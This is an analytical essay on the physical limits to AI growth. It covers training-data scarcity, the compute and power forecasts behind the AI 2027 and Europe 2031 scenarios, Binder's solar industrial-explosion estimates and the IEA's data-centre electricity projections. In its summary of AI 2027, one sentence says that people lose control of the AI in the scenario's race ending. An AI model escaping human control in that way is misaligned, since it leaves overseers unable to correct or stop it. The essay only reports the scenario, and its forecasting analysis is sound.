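A worldwide total also doesn't show shortages of particular kinds of data. Epoch AI thought medical records and protein sequences were too scarce to add much to the general stock, but a developer building a medical model needs medical records. Synthetic data is a weak substitute because, although a model can write a plausible patient history, no program can check whether the treatment would have worked.

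Website owners have also been closing off text that used to be open. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) studied the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Between 2023 and 2024, owners told crawlers to stay away from about 5% of its text, and from more than 28% of the text in its most actively maintained sources, where much of the best new writing appears. Terms of service restricted 45% of the collection.

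Copyright raises the price of good text more than it reduces the supply. OpenAI has signed licences with publishers including *The Atlantic* and *TIME*. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but that this did not excuse its library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At perhaps 120,000 tokens each, those books hold 60 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of Llama 3's training data. Losing them would barely change a forecast of token supply, but it could considerably weaken a model's knowledge of history or law.

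The largest stocks of non-public text are private messages and social media posts. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that messaging apps and content platforms each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that adding both to a high estimate of the public web would delay the shortage by a year and a half. They doubted that anyone would benefit that much, because much of the writing is poor and using it would violate its writers' privacy. The text is also split among rival companies such as Meta and Google, so no single training run could use all of it.

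## AI 2027 and Europe 2031

Epoch AI's researchers estimated how much compute a training run could use in 2030, but they didn't describe what companies or governments would do with it. AI 2027 and Europe 2031 describe that in stories about the near future, each with its calculations in a separate document. Europe 2031 borrows much of its arithmetic from AI 2027.

An earlier narrative, *Situational Awareness*, dealt with power directly. This series of essays, published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, imagined a single training cluster drawing 100 GW by about 2030, more than a fifth of American electricity production. Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the tightest limit on supply and argued that natural gas could meet the need. The shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate nearly 150 GW continuously. A 100 GW cluster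 would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months at three wells a month each. In his view the real obstacles were permits and climate commitments. Gas itself was plentiful, but the wait for turbines has since made his estimate of about two years to build a gas plant as outdated as Epoch AI's similar assumption.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* with four co-authors and released it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best humans at every mental task that December. People lose control of the AI in the ending where the race continues, and keep it in the ending where they slow down. The story reached a large audience, including people in government. The five writers tried to make the scenario accurate as a prediction and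 chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement on chips and power, co-author Romeo Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

| End of year | Stock (million H100-equivalents) | Power for each (kW) | Total power (GW) |
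|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 2025 | 18 | 0.75 | 15 |
| 2026 | 40 | 0.7 | 29 |
| 2027 | 100 | 0.55 | 62 |

The growth rate has two parts. Chips get 1.35 times as efficient each year, and factories make 1.65 times as many of them (measured by area). Packaging and high-bandwidth memory determine the production growth. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year, but it had just expanded it 2.5-fold in one year, so Dean assumed that capacity would double annually. He then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package, and treated memory the same way.

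Wafers were not scarce at first. AI chips took up about 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, and Dean expected them to need no more than about 40% by 2027. After that, he expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

In AI 2027, the forecast gives AI a smaller effect on hardware than the story does. OpenBrain has superhuman AI researchers for much of 2027, yet their chip designs raise the efficiency of the average new chip only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, because better designs still have to be made in the same factories.

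The leading company's compute grows faster than the world's because its share of the total rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027, while the shares of smaller companies and cloud customers shrink. With global growth and the rising share combined, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold in three years.

Dean estimated power only at the end, by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. This gave about 10 GW for the leading company and 60 GW worldwide, including 50 GW in the United States. He didn't check whether anyone could supply that much, but he did compare the American figure with the country's generating capacity and found that AI would need about 3.5% of it. Because power stations don't all run at once, 50 GW is a larger share of what they produce on average, about a tenth. Dean also expected American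 capacity to grow by only 70 GW over the period, and AI would need at least 40 GW of that.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain spends both compute and money on training data. It uses a fifth of its compute to generate synthetic data through 2026, and slightly more than a quarter in early 2027. It also pays people about $4 billion a year to record themselves working through long tasks.

### What reaches the story

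Few of these numbers appear in the narrative. A box for 2026 gives global AI power as 38 GW and OpenBrain's as 6 GW. The global figure is about a third higher than the 29 GW in Dean's table, and the story doesn't explain the difference. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe OpenBrain's data centres in late 2025 as a network of campuses with 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 GW of power, joined by fibre so that they can work almost as one.

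Scarce compute does shape the plot of AI 2027. By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. The copies speed up the discovery of better algorithms only about 50-fold, because they don't have enough chips for their experiments. A shortage of chips is also China's main handicap. American officials consider seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's rivals, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

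Electricity does not constrain AI growth in the main story of *AI 2027*. China builds its largest data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear plant and has the power ready at least a year before it has the chips to use it. Nobody waits for a transformer or a grid connection. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, remarked in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people seemed to have missed the supplements. Those readers would have had little reason to think that anyone had considered physical limits.

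### The hardware arrived roughly on schedule

Dean's figures for OpenBrain, the leading company in the story, have held up well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 GW in 2025, compared with 2.5 million and 2 GW for OpenBrain. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic, close to the story's 6 GW. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Dean's figure is 10 GW.

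The worldwide count of chips was also close to Dean's 18 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million in January 2026.

Dean was less accurate about electricity, the only input he didn't test. His estimate of 15 GW worldwide at the end of 2025 is half of Epoch AI's 30 GW. OpenAI's hardware, though newer than most, needed about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent, while Dean assumed 0.75 kW. If efficiency improves from OpenAI's level at the rate he expected, his 100 million H100-equivalents will need about 80 GW at the end of 2027 instead of 62 GW.

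AI 2027 is furthest off on the size of training runs. In its scenario, OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-1 between July 2025 and February 2026 with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most one-fortieth as much compute. OpenAI may have trained a larger model without disclosing it, but companies seem to have used their new chips for other things. An accurate forecast of total compute is therefore not enough to predict the size of the largest training run.

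### Europe 2031 and the limit on EUV machines

Europe 2031, released in June 2026 by Daan Juijn and seven co-authors, is about what happens to Europe if others control most of the world's AI. In an epilogue, Europe changes course and builds far more data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) is based on the AI Futures Project's numbers from AI 2027, which don't depend on that scenario's other predictions.

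The forecast has AI capacity growing from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Capacity used to grow 3.4-fold a year, but in the forecast it grows 2.2-fold now and only 1.25-fold by 2031. This slowdown has the largest effect on the result, since five years of steady 2.2-fold growth would turn 30 GW into more than 1,500 GW.

The AI Futures Project's earlier figure was 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 lowers it on the grounds that supply-chain bottlenecks, above all in EUV lithography, will hold back growth, and says the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work does the same. The old figure was also hard to reconcile with Dean's supplement. Growing from 62 GW at the end of 2027 to 435 GW three years later requires 1.9-fold growth a year, but Dean had predicted that chip production would by then be growing only 1.25-fold a year. His table has the industry adding 33 GW in 2027.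 If annual additions then grew by 25% a year through 2030, the total would reach only about 220 GW. Newer chips draw more power for their size, which would close some of the gap but probably not most of it. The new forecast can be higher than 220 GW because it starts from twice as much capacity in 2025 as Dean expected.

The authors then checked their result against the number of EUV machines. Building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, they assumed that about 700 machines will exist by 2031. Working only on AI chips from 2026 onwards, these could produce enough for 780 to 870 GW. Phones, computers and other products need the machines too, so the authors supposed that AI gets half:

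0.5 × 780 to 870 GW = 390 to 435 GW

Europe 2031 rounds the upper end to 430 GW and describes its own estimate of 373 GW as within a "conservative upper bound". The margin is thin. About 30 GW of the 373 already existed in 2026, so EUV machines have to produce chips for at least 343 GW more, and for more than that if operators retire old chips. If AI got 40% of EUV capacity instead of half, the total would be 312 to 348 GW, and only the top of that range would be enough. Half is an assumption, and a large share for an industry that used 3% of TSMC's most advanced lines in 2023. It may well be achievable, because AI companies can outbid phone makers. But the check shows that the forecast is possible if AI takes nearly half of the world's most advanced chip production, which is a weaker result than "conservative" suggests.

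The forecast mentions packaging and memory, which limit chip production in AI 2027, only as reasons why actual output will fall short of what the EUV machines could support. It gives no figures for either.

The regional shares come from a different method. For Europe, Europe 2031 counts data centres of at least 10 megawatts that companies had built or announced, which gives about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, a little over 5% of the world total. It assumes that most announced projects will go ahead but acknowledges that some may not. It assigns 15% to China, a bit less than 70% to the United States and 11% to the rest of the world. Measuring capacity in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing power, because its chips use more power for the same work. China has about 11% of today's capacity in gigawatts but only 5% in H100-equivalents.

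In the epilogue, Europe's share reaches 15% by 2031, with most of the gain coming from the United States' share. The world total stays the same because chip factories already produce nearly as much as they can, so a data centre in France uses chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The scenario treats chips as the binding constraint, which fits the evidence from 2026.

### Do these scenarios ignore the physical world?

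Critics have accused both scenarios of leaving out physical constraints. One made the broadest version of the argument in June 2026, soon after Europe 2031 appeared. The critic argued that people who study AI risk have inherited economists' habit of describing growth in terms of capital and labour while taking energy and materials for granted. Europe 2031 projects hundreds of gigawatts without examining what resources they would require. Copper ore is getting poorer, so each tonne of metal takes more energy to extract, while AI and the move away from fossil fuels compete for the same minerals. The critic doesn't accuse the scenario of carelessness and thinks it achieves its aim, but within a framework that leaves out these questions.

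In both AI 2027 and Europe 2031, AI growth slows when chip factories, which depend on physical equipment such as EUV machines, can't keep up with demand. The criticism that these forecasts ignore physical constraints is therefore partly wrong, but it is right about most other inputs.

| Input | AI 2027 | Europe 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and memory | Set the growth of chip output | Mentioned, without figures |
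| Wafers and EUV machines | Slow growth after 2027 | Slow growth and cap the total |
| Power plants | Power use follows from the number of chips | Capacity in GW, with no check on supply |
| Grid connections | Absent | Help decide where Europe builds |
| Training data | Costs compute and money | Absent |
| Fuel | Absent | Absent |
| Minerals | A note on why they wouldn't run out | Absent |

Europe 2031 acknowledges that grid connections are scarce. It suggests building on old industrial land in Germany or Poland that already has gigawatt-scale connections, and says Europe might attract data centres if it could offer power sooner than other regions. But in its forecast, the availability of connections affects only where the chips go.

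A simple check on power would have compared the forecast with the supply of gas turbines. At 1.25-fold growth, the world adds about 75 GW of AI capacity in the final year. Running all of it on private gas plants would require 98 to 128 GW of new plant, including the IEA's 30% to 70% margin for reliability. That is about as much as the 111 GW that Jefferies expects turbine makers to produce for all customers in 2030. Gas alone is therefore very unlikely to be enough, but this doesn't rule out the forecast, because data centres can also use solar farms, batteries, nuclear plants and spare grid capacity.

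The American share of Europe 2031's total is about 250 GW. At an average load of 60%, that would use 1,300 TWh a year, nearly a third of what the United States generated in 2023. Epoch AI's own projections for 2030 ranged from just over 50 GW to 100 GW. Europe 2031's total is also far above the IEA's projections for data centres.

The omission matters little for the next year or two, because a forecast needs only the tightest constraint, and that is probably still chips. It matters more toward 2031, when the chip limit would allow annual additions several times larger than today's. Some of the power lines those additions need would already have to be under construction.

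The complaint about minerals is harder to assess. Neither scenario estimates how much copper 370 GW of data centres would need, and the critic concedes that nobody has added AI's mineral needs to those of the energy transition. This is a gap in the forecasts, but it is no reason to lower the 370 GW figure until somebody estimates the combined demand.

### Objections to the dates

Much of the criticism of AI 2027 concerns the separate model that predicts when AI will be able to do a top programmer's job, rather than infrastructure. That model starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to the AI Futures Project, this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

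One of the model's two main curves assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for all the doublings that could ever happen is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

So the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, whether the AI starts with tasks of one second or one day. The model stops using the curve once it passes a chosen threshold, so it doesn't predict tasks of infinite length. But critics could fairly object that the early date depended heavily on the 10% figure, for which the authors offered little evidence. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its median date back by a year and a half. It later replaced a chart after finding that it had drawn the curve incorrectly.

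None of this affects the compute forecast. Dean says its sections on chip production and on who gets the chips are relatively independent of the story, while the later sections, on how OpenBrain uses its chips, depend on it far more. A reader can therefore reject the 2027 date and still accept the forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents.

Less compute would slow progress, but how much depends on the kind of shortage. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, so if scarce power halved it at every date, the company would reach each level about seven months late. If the shortage instead cut growth to 1.5-fold a year, the 40-fold increase that Dean expects in three years would take nine years. Pointing out that power is scarce doesn't show which of these would happen, and only the slower growth would seriously change the scenario.

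### Factories that build factories

A third group of objections concerns the period after AI automates research. People who work on infrastructure find this part of AI 2027 the least believable, because building things takes time however intelligent the planner is.

In the ending where the race continues, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI directs construction and governments waive most rules. By the end of that year, the zones are making a million robots a month. On their own they would double in size about once a year, but trade with the ordinary economy makes them grow faster. The AI Futures Project modeled this buildup on the American conversion to war production in the 1940s and assumed that superintelligent AI could manage a similar conversion about five times as fast.

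Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs well under a million tons and makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. This comparison is suggestive, but it leaves out the steel mills, mines and power stations that supply the plant, all of which would have to double too. On minerals, they expect superintelligent AI to find new mines and send robots to strip the seabed, but they give no quantities.

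Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which the AI Futures Project largely agrees with, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines assemble almost anything. By the last stage the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho responded to claims of this kind in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026). They observe that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how difficult particular technologies are to build. People predict nanotechnology or spacecraft near the speed of light within a year or two of automated research. They may be right, but they assume that a lack of skilled workers is the main obstacle to such technologies.

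They propose that some researchers pick one technology and define it exactly, state what the AI can do and how many copies exist, and then work out how long development would take or what it would need. They argue that economic growth is a poor substitute for this analysis because a hundredfold rise in output wouldn't show whether anyone could build a particular weapon.

People may not be able to predict what a superintelligence would invent, but Denain and Ho argue that this isn't necessary. If a billion AIs at the level of human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The argument works in only one direction, because smarter AIs might succeed where expert-level ones would fail. Both sides could still use a negative result to identify which extra abilities they disagree about.

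This kind of work has precedents. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples and that a list of failures might look much worse. They could think of only one public example of the kind of work they want for AI, a study of solar power by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

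### Solar power that doubles in weeks

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) first estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow with existing technology. It uses official tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. These tables include the steel, ore and electricity that the car-factory comparison leaves out. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it could, output would double about once a year. If it reinvested only half of that, doubling would take 20 months.

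Energy is the slowest part to reproduce. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates that a solar-powered electricity sector built with today's methods takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. No economy that depends on it can grow faster than that allows. He then designed a system to be as quick to copy as possible. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, it takes 0.90 megajoules to build for each watt it delivers on average. One watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system repays its energy in:

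0.90 ÷ 0.0864 ≈ 10.4 days

The factories that make the panels and cables take energy to build as well. Normally a factory spreads that cost over decades of output, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks most factories are only weeks old and have produced very little. The cost per panel therefore rises with the growth rate. Binder's figures give:

payback in days = 10.4 + 154 × daily growth rate

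The fastest possible growth rate is one divided by the payback time. Solving the two together gives a payback time of about 19 days and growth of 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across the four designs he considered, it ranges from 9 to 23 days.

Much of the gain comes from making the panels flimsy. Today's panels have to survive 25 years outdoors, which accounts for most of their mass. Binder's panels last one year, which is long enough if the whole fleet doubles many times in that year. His design also uses perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale, and assumes decades of engineering progress.

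The calculation also assumes that robot labour is abundant, factories sit close together, materials arrive just in time for the next step, and nobody has to wait for permission to use land. Delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain would still leave a doubling time of between ten days and a month. Twelve days is a generous allowance for manufacturing but not for the grid, where a single new line takes years.

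Materials would limit growth only once the system was very large, but at this speed it would soon reach that size. At around 100 terawatts, the panels would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. The world now uses 18 terawatts. Doubling every 16 days, the system would grow from 18 to 100 terawatts in 40 days. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder expects that other cell designs could do without caesium. Copper would last until about 1,000 terawatts, roughly two months later. Mining would have to expand as fast as the system, and new mines are slow to open today.

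The result is also an upper bound for one sector, and assumes that all the energy goes into building more of the same system and nothing else runs short first. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up but is less sure about robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from first principles. The uncertainty about chips is important because they are the limiting factor in both AI 2027 and Europe 2031.

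Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems fair, and Denain and Ho asked mainly for evidence of what is possible. They also wanted such studies to vary their assumptions about AI, whereas Binder's solar calculation simply assumes unlimited robot labour.

Binder expects the transition to be much slower than his upper bound. Starting from today's machines and factories, he estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AI could do all human work, and another two years to double again. At first there would be almost no robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Regulation would add delay, but he doubts it could stop the process while any country stood to gain by allowing it. For a utility deciding on a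 power line in 2026, the four-year estimate matters more than the 16-day figure.

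## The International Energy Agency's projections for data centres

The 370 GW in Europe 2031 is far above any International Energy Agency (IEA) projection. The IEA published its first full study of the subject, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025 and has updated its projections twice since. Its central figure for data centres' electricity use in 2030 rose only from 945 TWh to about 1,000 TWh, even though the largest technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026.

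### Counting servers instead of tasks

Analysts can't forecast AI's electricity use by multiplying the number of tasks people give it by the energy each task takes, because both numbers are changing too fast. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

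The IEA bases its projections of data centres' electricity use on the number of servers. It starts with the technology industry's projections of how many servers manufacturers will ship over the next five years, especially accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. These projections already allow for shortages. The IEA then estimates how much electricity the servers in use will draw and adds the electricity used by the rest of the building. According to the IEA, servers account for about 60% of the electricity used in a modern data centre on average. Cooling accounts for about 7% in the most efficient large sites and more than 30% in inefficient ones that companies run for themselves.

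Suppose manufacturers ship 1 GW of servers, which on average draw half their rated power. These servers use 4.4 TWh a year. If servers account for 60% of data centres' electricity use, the data centres that house them use 7.3 TWh a year.

In the 2025 Base Case, electricity use by data centres grows from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, or about 15% a year. Use by AI servers grows 30% a year and use by conventional servers 9%. The United States and China account for almost 80% of the increase.

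After 2030 growth slows sharply. Invezz's *Datacentre på vej til at overgå Japans elforbrug i 2030, siger IEA* (2025), a Danish news report on the study, puts the Base Case at about 1,200 TWh in 2035, which is growth of 5% a year. The industry's shipment projections don't extend that far, so the second half of the projection depends much more on the IEA's judgment.

### What separates the four cases

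The Base Case is one of four. The other three change the assumptions about AI adoption, efficiency or supply.

| Case | AI adoption | Supply | Use in 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Central estimate | Bottlenecks slow construction | About 1,200 |
| Lift-Off | Faster | More chip and equipment factories, shorter waits for the grid | Over 1,700 |
| High Efficiency | Same as Base | Same as Base | About 970 |
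| Headwinds | Slower | Local power shortages, tight supply chain | About 700 |

Lift-Off differs from the Base Case in that manufacturers and governments overcome bottlenecks in chip manufacturing, energy equipment and grid connections over time. Data centres' electricity use triples by 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. In Headwinds, the physical limits are more local, such as a region that can't supply a new site with power. Electricity use levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030, but computing keeps growing because newer equipment needs less electricity for the same work.

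High Efficiency has the same physical limits as the Base Case but assumes more efficient chips, software and buildings, which save roughly 200 TWh in 2035. This result is the easiest to interpret because High Efficiency is the only case that changes a single factor. Lift-Off and Headwinds change adoption and supply together, so they can't be used to estimate how much extra AI faster grid connections alone would allow. None of the four cases varies the supply of training data.

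### Why more spending left the projection almost unchanged

The IEA updated its projections in 2026. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025 and about 950 TWh in 2030, and the 2030 figure is only 5 TWh higher than in the first report. Meanwhile, leading cloud companies had announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, and developers had proposed far more projects.

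The companies' $715 billion of spending was weaker evidence against the Base Case than it appeared. The IEA estimates that its projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips, so $715 billion would buy only 14 to 18 GW even if the companies spent all of it on such sites. In the Base Case, manufacturers ship around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030.

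More money also doesn't produce more servers when a part is scarce. In 2025 the scarce part was advanced packaging, and by early 2026 it was high-bandwidth memory. A leading AI processor system had less than 150 gigabytes of this memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a factory that switches to AI memory produces fewer gigabytes in total.

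Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so some of the extra spending went on higher prices rather than more memory. Stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks', leaving little to cushion a further rise in demand. A new factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so factories ordered in early 2026 could add little supply before 2028.

The IEA cites analysts who estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The Base Case requires close to that amount, which leaves little room for a much higher case in the next year or two, so the IEA moved Lift-Off closer to the Base Case in the near term. It also made the Headwinds and High Efficiency cases diverge from the Base Case later than before, because companies had already committed so much money. The range across the cases became narrower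 before 2030 and wider afterwards, when new factories could relieve the shortages.

The IEA estimates that a grid connection takes five to ten years in many places, longer than the wait for transformers or gas turbines. Developers have responded by proposing their own gas plants. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the agency's latest outlook, puts the gas capacity planned for American data centres at about 180 GW in August 2026, nearly as much as that of all the gas plants in the European Union. Earlier in the year, the IEA expected only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030. Satellite images showed that land clearing or construction had started at about a fifth of the American projects.

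The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised the projection for data centres' electricity use in 2030 to roughly 1,000 TWh. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), the projection comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, so it depends on governments following the policies they have announced. The IEA says that shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment "moderate our outlook", and it expects them to last for some years (quoted in Asianet Newsable, 2026).

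A 5% increase is well within the estimate's uncertainty. The IEA doesn't say how much higher its projection would have been without the shortages.

### Data centres use about half of their capacity

The November outlook also gives capacity in gigawatts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the world has 120 GW of data centres of all kinds and will add another 120 GW by the end of the decade. Comparing capacity with electricity use gives the average load:

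485 TWh ÷ (120 GW × 8.76) = 485 ÷ 1,051 ≈ 46%

The two inputs are from different dates, because the electricity figure covers 2025 and the capacity figure is from late 2026. If use grew by another 15% in 2026, it reached about 558 TWh and the load was 53%. The true figure is probably close to half, as Epoch AI assumed for American data centres in 2024. For 2030 the IEA's numbers imply almost the same load:

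1,000 TWh ÷ (240 GW × 8.76) ≈ 48%

Data centres use only about half of their capacity on average because operators fill their buildings gradually, keep spare servers for busy periods and rarely run every machine at full power. Running 240 GW continuously would take 2,100 TWh a year, more than twice what the IEA expects. Utilities still have to be able to meet peak demand, so planners consider gigawatts as well as terawatt-hours.

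The average load could change as AI takes a larger share of capacity. If customers are waiting, the owner of a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars has good reason to keep it busy. With 240 GW installed, every five percentage points of average load adds 105 TWh a year, twice the IEA's latest revision.

### Why Europe 2031 expects so much more capacity

The IEA projects 240 GW for all data centres in 2030, including those that don't run AI. Europe 2031 gives 370 GW for AI alone, based on growth in chip production and checked against the number of EUV machines. The gap between the two figures for AI alone would therefore be larger than 130 GW.

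The IEA projects that three-quarters of new data-centre capacity, or 90 GW, will be for AI. The world had about 30 GW of AI capacity at the start of 2026. If it added 20 GW during the year, the IEA's figures imply a total of about 140 GW in 2030, some 230 GW less than the figure in *Europe 2031*.

Almost none of this difference comes from the starting points. The IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will rise slightly more than threefold from 2025, to 465 TWh in 2030, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025. At average loads of 46% to 60%, that corresponds to 29 to 37 GW of capacity, close to the 30 GW at the start of Europe 2031.

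A difference in dates might explain a third of the gap. If Europe 2031's figure is for the end of 2031, removing the final year's 25% growth leaves about 300 GW. If it is for the start of that year, the dates are almost the same.

The rest comes from how fast chip production grows. Annual shipments of AI accelerators grow by a factor of 2.2 over five years in the IEA's Base Case, while total AI capacity in Europe 2031 grows by the same factor in a single year before growth slows. Shipments and total capacity are different quantities, but annual additions to capacity can be compared directly. The IEA's projections imply 20 to 25 GW of new AI capacity a year, and Europe 2031 needs an average of 68 GW.

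Europe 2031 gives no figures for memory, but its total can be checked against the IEA's memory limit of 25 GW a year, which covers servers alone. If servers draw 60% of a site's electricity, that limit supports about 42 GW of complete data centres a year, or 83 GW over 2026 and 2027. Europe 2031 needs 340 GW of additions in five years, which leaves 257 GW for the last three. To support that, memory output would have to grow about 40% a year from 2028.

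This is fast but not absurd, since estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2024 put memory growth at 45% to 60% a year. Memory supply therefore rules out Europe 2031's pace over the next year or two but not its total, unless the memory each chip needs keeps growing as quickly as it has.

Financing is a more serious difficulty. At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, another 340 GW would cost $14 trillion to $17 trillion, about four times what the IEA's projection requires. The IEA already thinks its projection requires more than technology companies can pay from their own funds. Normally cash-rich AI companies borrowed about $200 billion in 2025. Late that year, investors became more cautious, and the newer cloud companies lost almost all the market value they had gained since March.

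At a load of 48%, 370 GW of AI capacity would use about 1,560 TWh a year. Adding the 485 TWh that the IEA expects other data centres to use in 2030 gives more than 2,000 TWh, well above the IEA's projection for 2035, even in its Lift-Off Case.

The IEA's projection looks cautious, while Europe 2031's looks closer to an upper limit. The IEA has tracked 93 large AI sites by satellite. When finished, they will add 33 GW, more than a third of the AI capacity it expects the whole world to add by 2030, so not many more such sites would be needed to exceed its projection. But Europe 2031's total assumes that investors will pay for several times as much capacity and that power suppliers will connect it, and Europe 2031 does not check either assumption.

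### How far to trust the central figure

The IEA has to estimate even the current electricity use of data centres, because technology companies disclose little about it. When the IEA wrote its 2026 report, the latest full year for which the big cloud companies had published figures was 2024. The IEA worked out the electricity use of Amazon's cloud business from figures for water.

The IEA reports that data-centre electricity use grew 17% in 2025, in line with its first projection. This match is weaker evidence for the projection than it appears, because the IEA infers electricity use largely from server shipments, which are also the main input to its projections. A mistake about how heavily servers are used would affect both figures in the same way, so they would still agree.

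Server shipments and satellite images have an advantage over company announcements, because a developer can announce a data centre without ordering anything for it. They are good evidence of how much equipment exists, but not of how heavily it is used. Companies could show this by publishing each site's metered electricity use, and the IEA has asked them to disclose more.

Another objection is that for many years the IEA's main scenarios showed annual solar installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising. Some recent projections are similar. Creamer Media's *Age of Electricity is here, IEA declares* reports that in one 2025 scenario, annual solar additions stay at about 540 GW until 2035. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* (2026) says that in a February 2026 electricity report, the agency expected additions to rise that year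 and then fall slightly.

The IEA replies that none of its scenarios is a forecast. The scenario with flat solar growth also assumes that governments adopt no new policies, so any new policy breaks that assumption. This defence is reasonable for that scenario but less so for the data-centre figures, because the IEA calls its Base Case a central projection and a balanced assessment, and most readers will treat it as the agency's best guess.

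Solar panels and AI chips both come from factories that can expand, and in both cases the IEA expected rapid growth to slow soon. The number of AI servers in use has grown 18-fold since 2020, yet accelerator shipments in the Base Case grow only about 17% a year. Evidence from memory factories and equipment makers supports a slowdown over the next two years, whereas the solar projections never had such evidence. After that the comparison is more worrying, and the projected 5% annual growth in electricity use after 2030 looks like the same habit of expecting rapid growth to slow.

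The IEA may also be treating temporary shortages as if they would last. It says memory could already support up to 25 GW of AI servers a year, but its Base Case has only around 20 GW a year being added in 2030, when the factories now under construction will be running. Memory can't be the reason for the lower number. The reason might be slow grid connections, since a power line that nobody has begun to plan could easily be unfinished in 2030, or it might be weaker demand or a lack of finance. The IEA's published explanation doesn't separate these causes. The difference matters because a government can speed up grid connections but can't do much about investors who have lost interest in AI.

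The IEA acknowledges that electricity use could be higher than it projects after 2030 as bottlenecks ease, which is what happens in the Lift-Off case. Planners making decisions about the 2030s should probably give Lift-Off more weight than its place as an alternative case suggests.

### The 2026 war and the cost of energy

The war in the Middle East caused a shock that none of the 2025 cases included. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the channel between Iran and Oman. The IEA calls the disruption there the largest energy supply shock in history, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). The world also temporarily lost nearly 20% of its liquefied natural gas supply. The Tribune's *Global power demand to rise in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reports that gas prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest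 level since the energy crisis of 2022–2023, and that some power companies switched from gas to coal.

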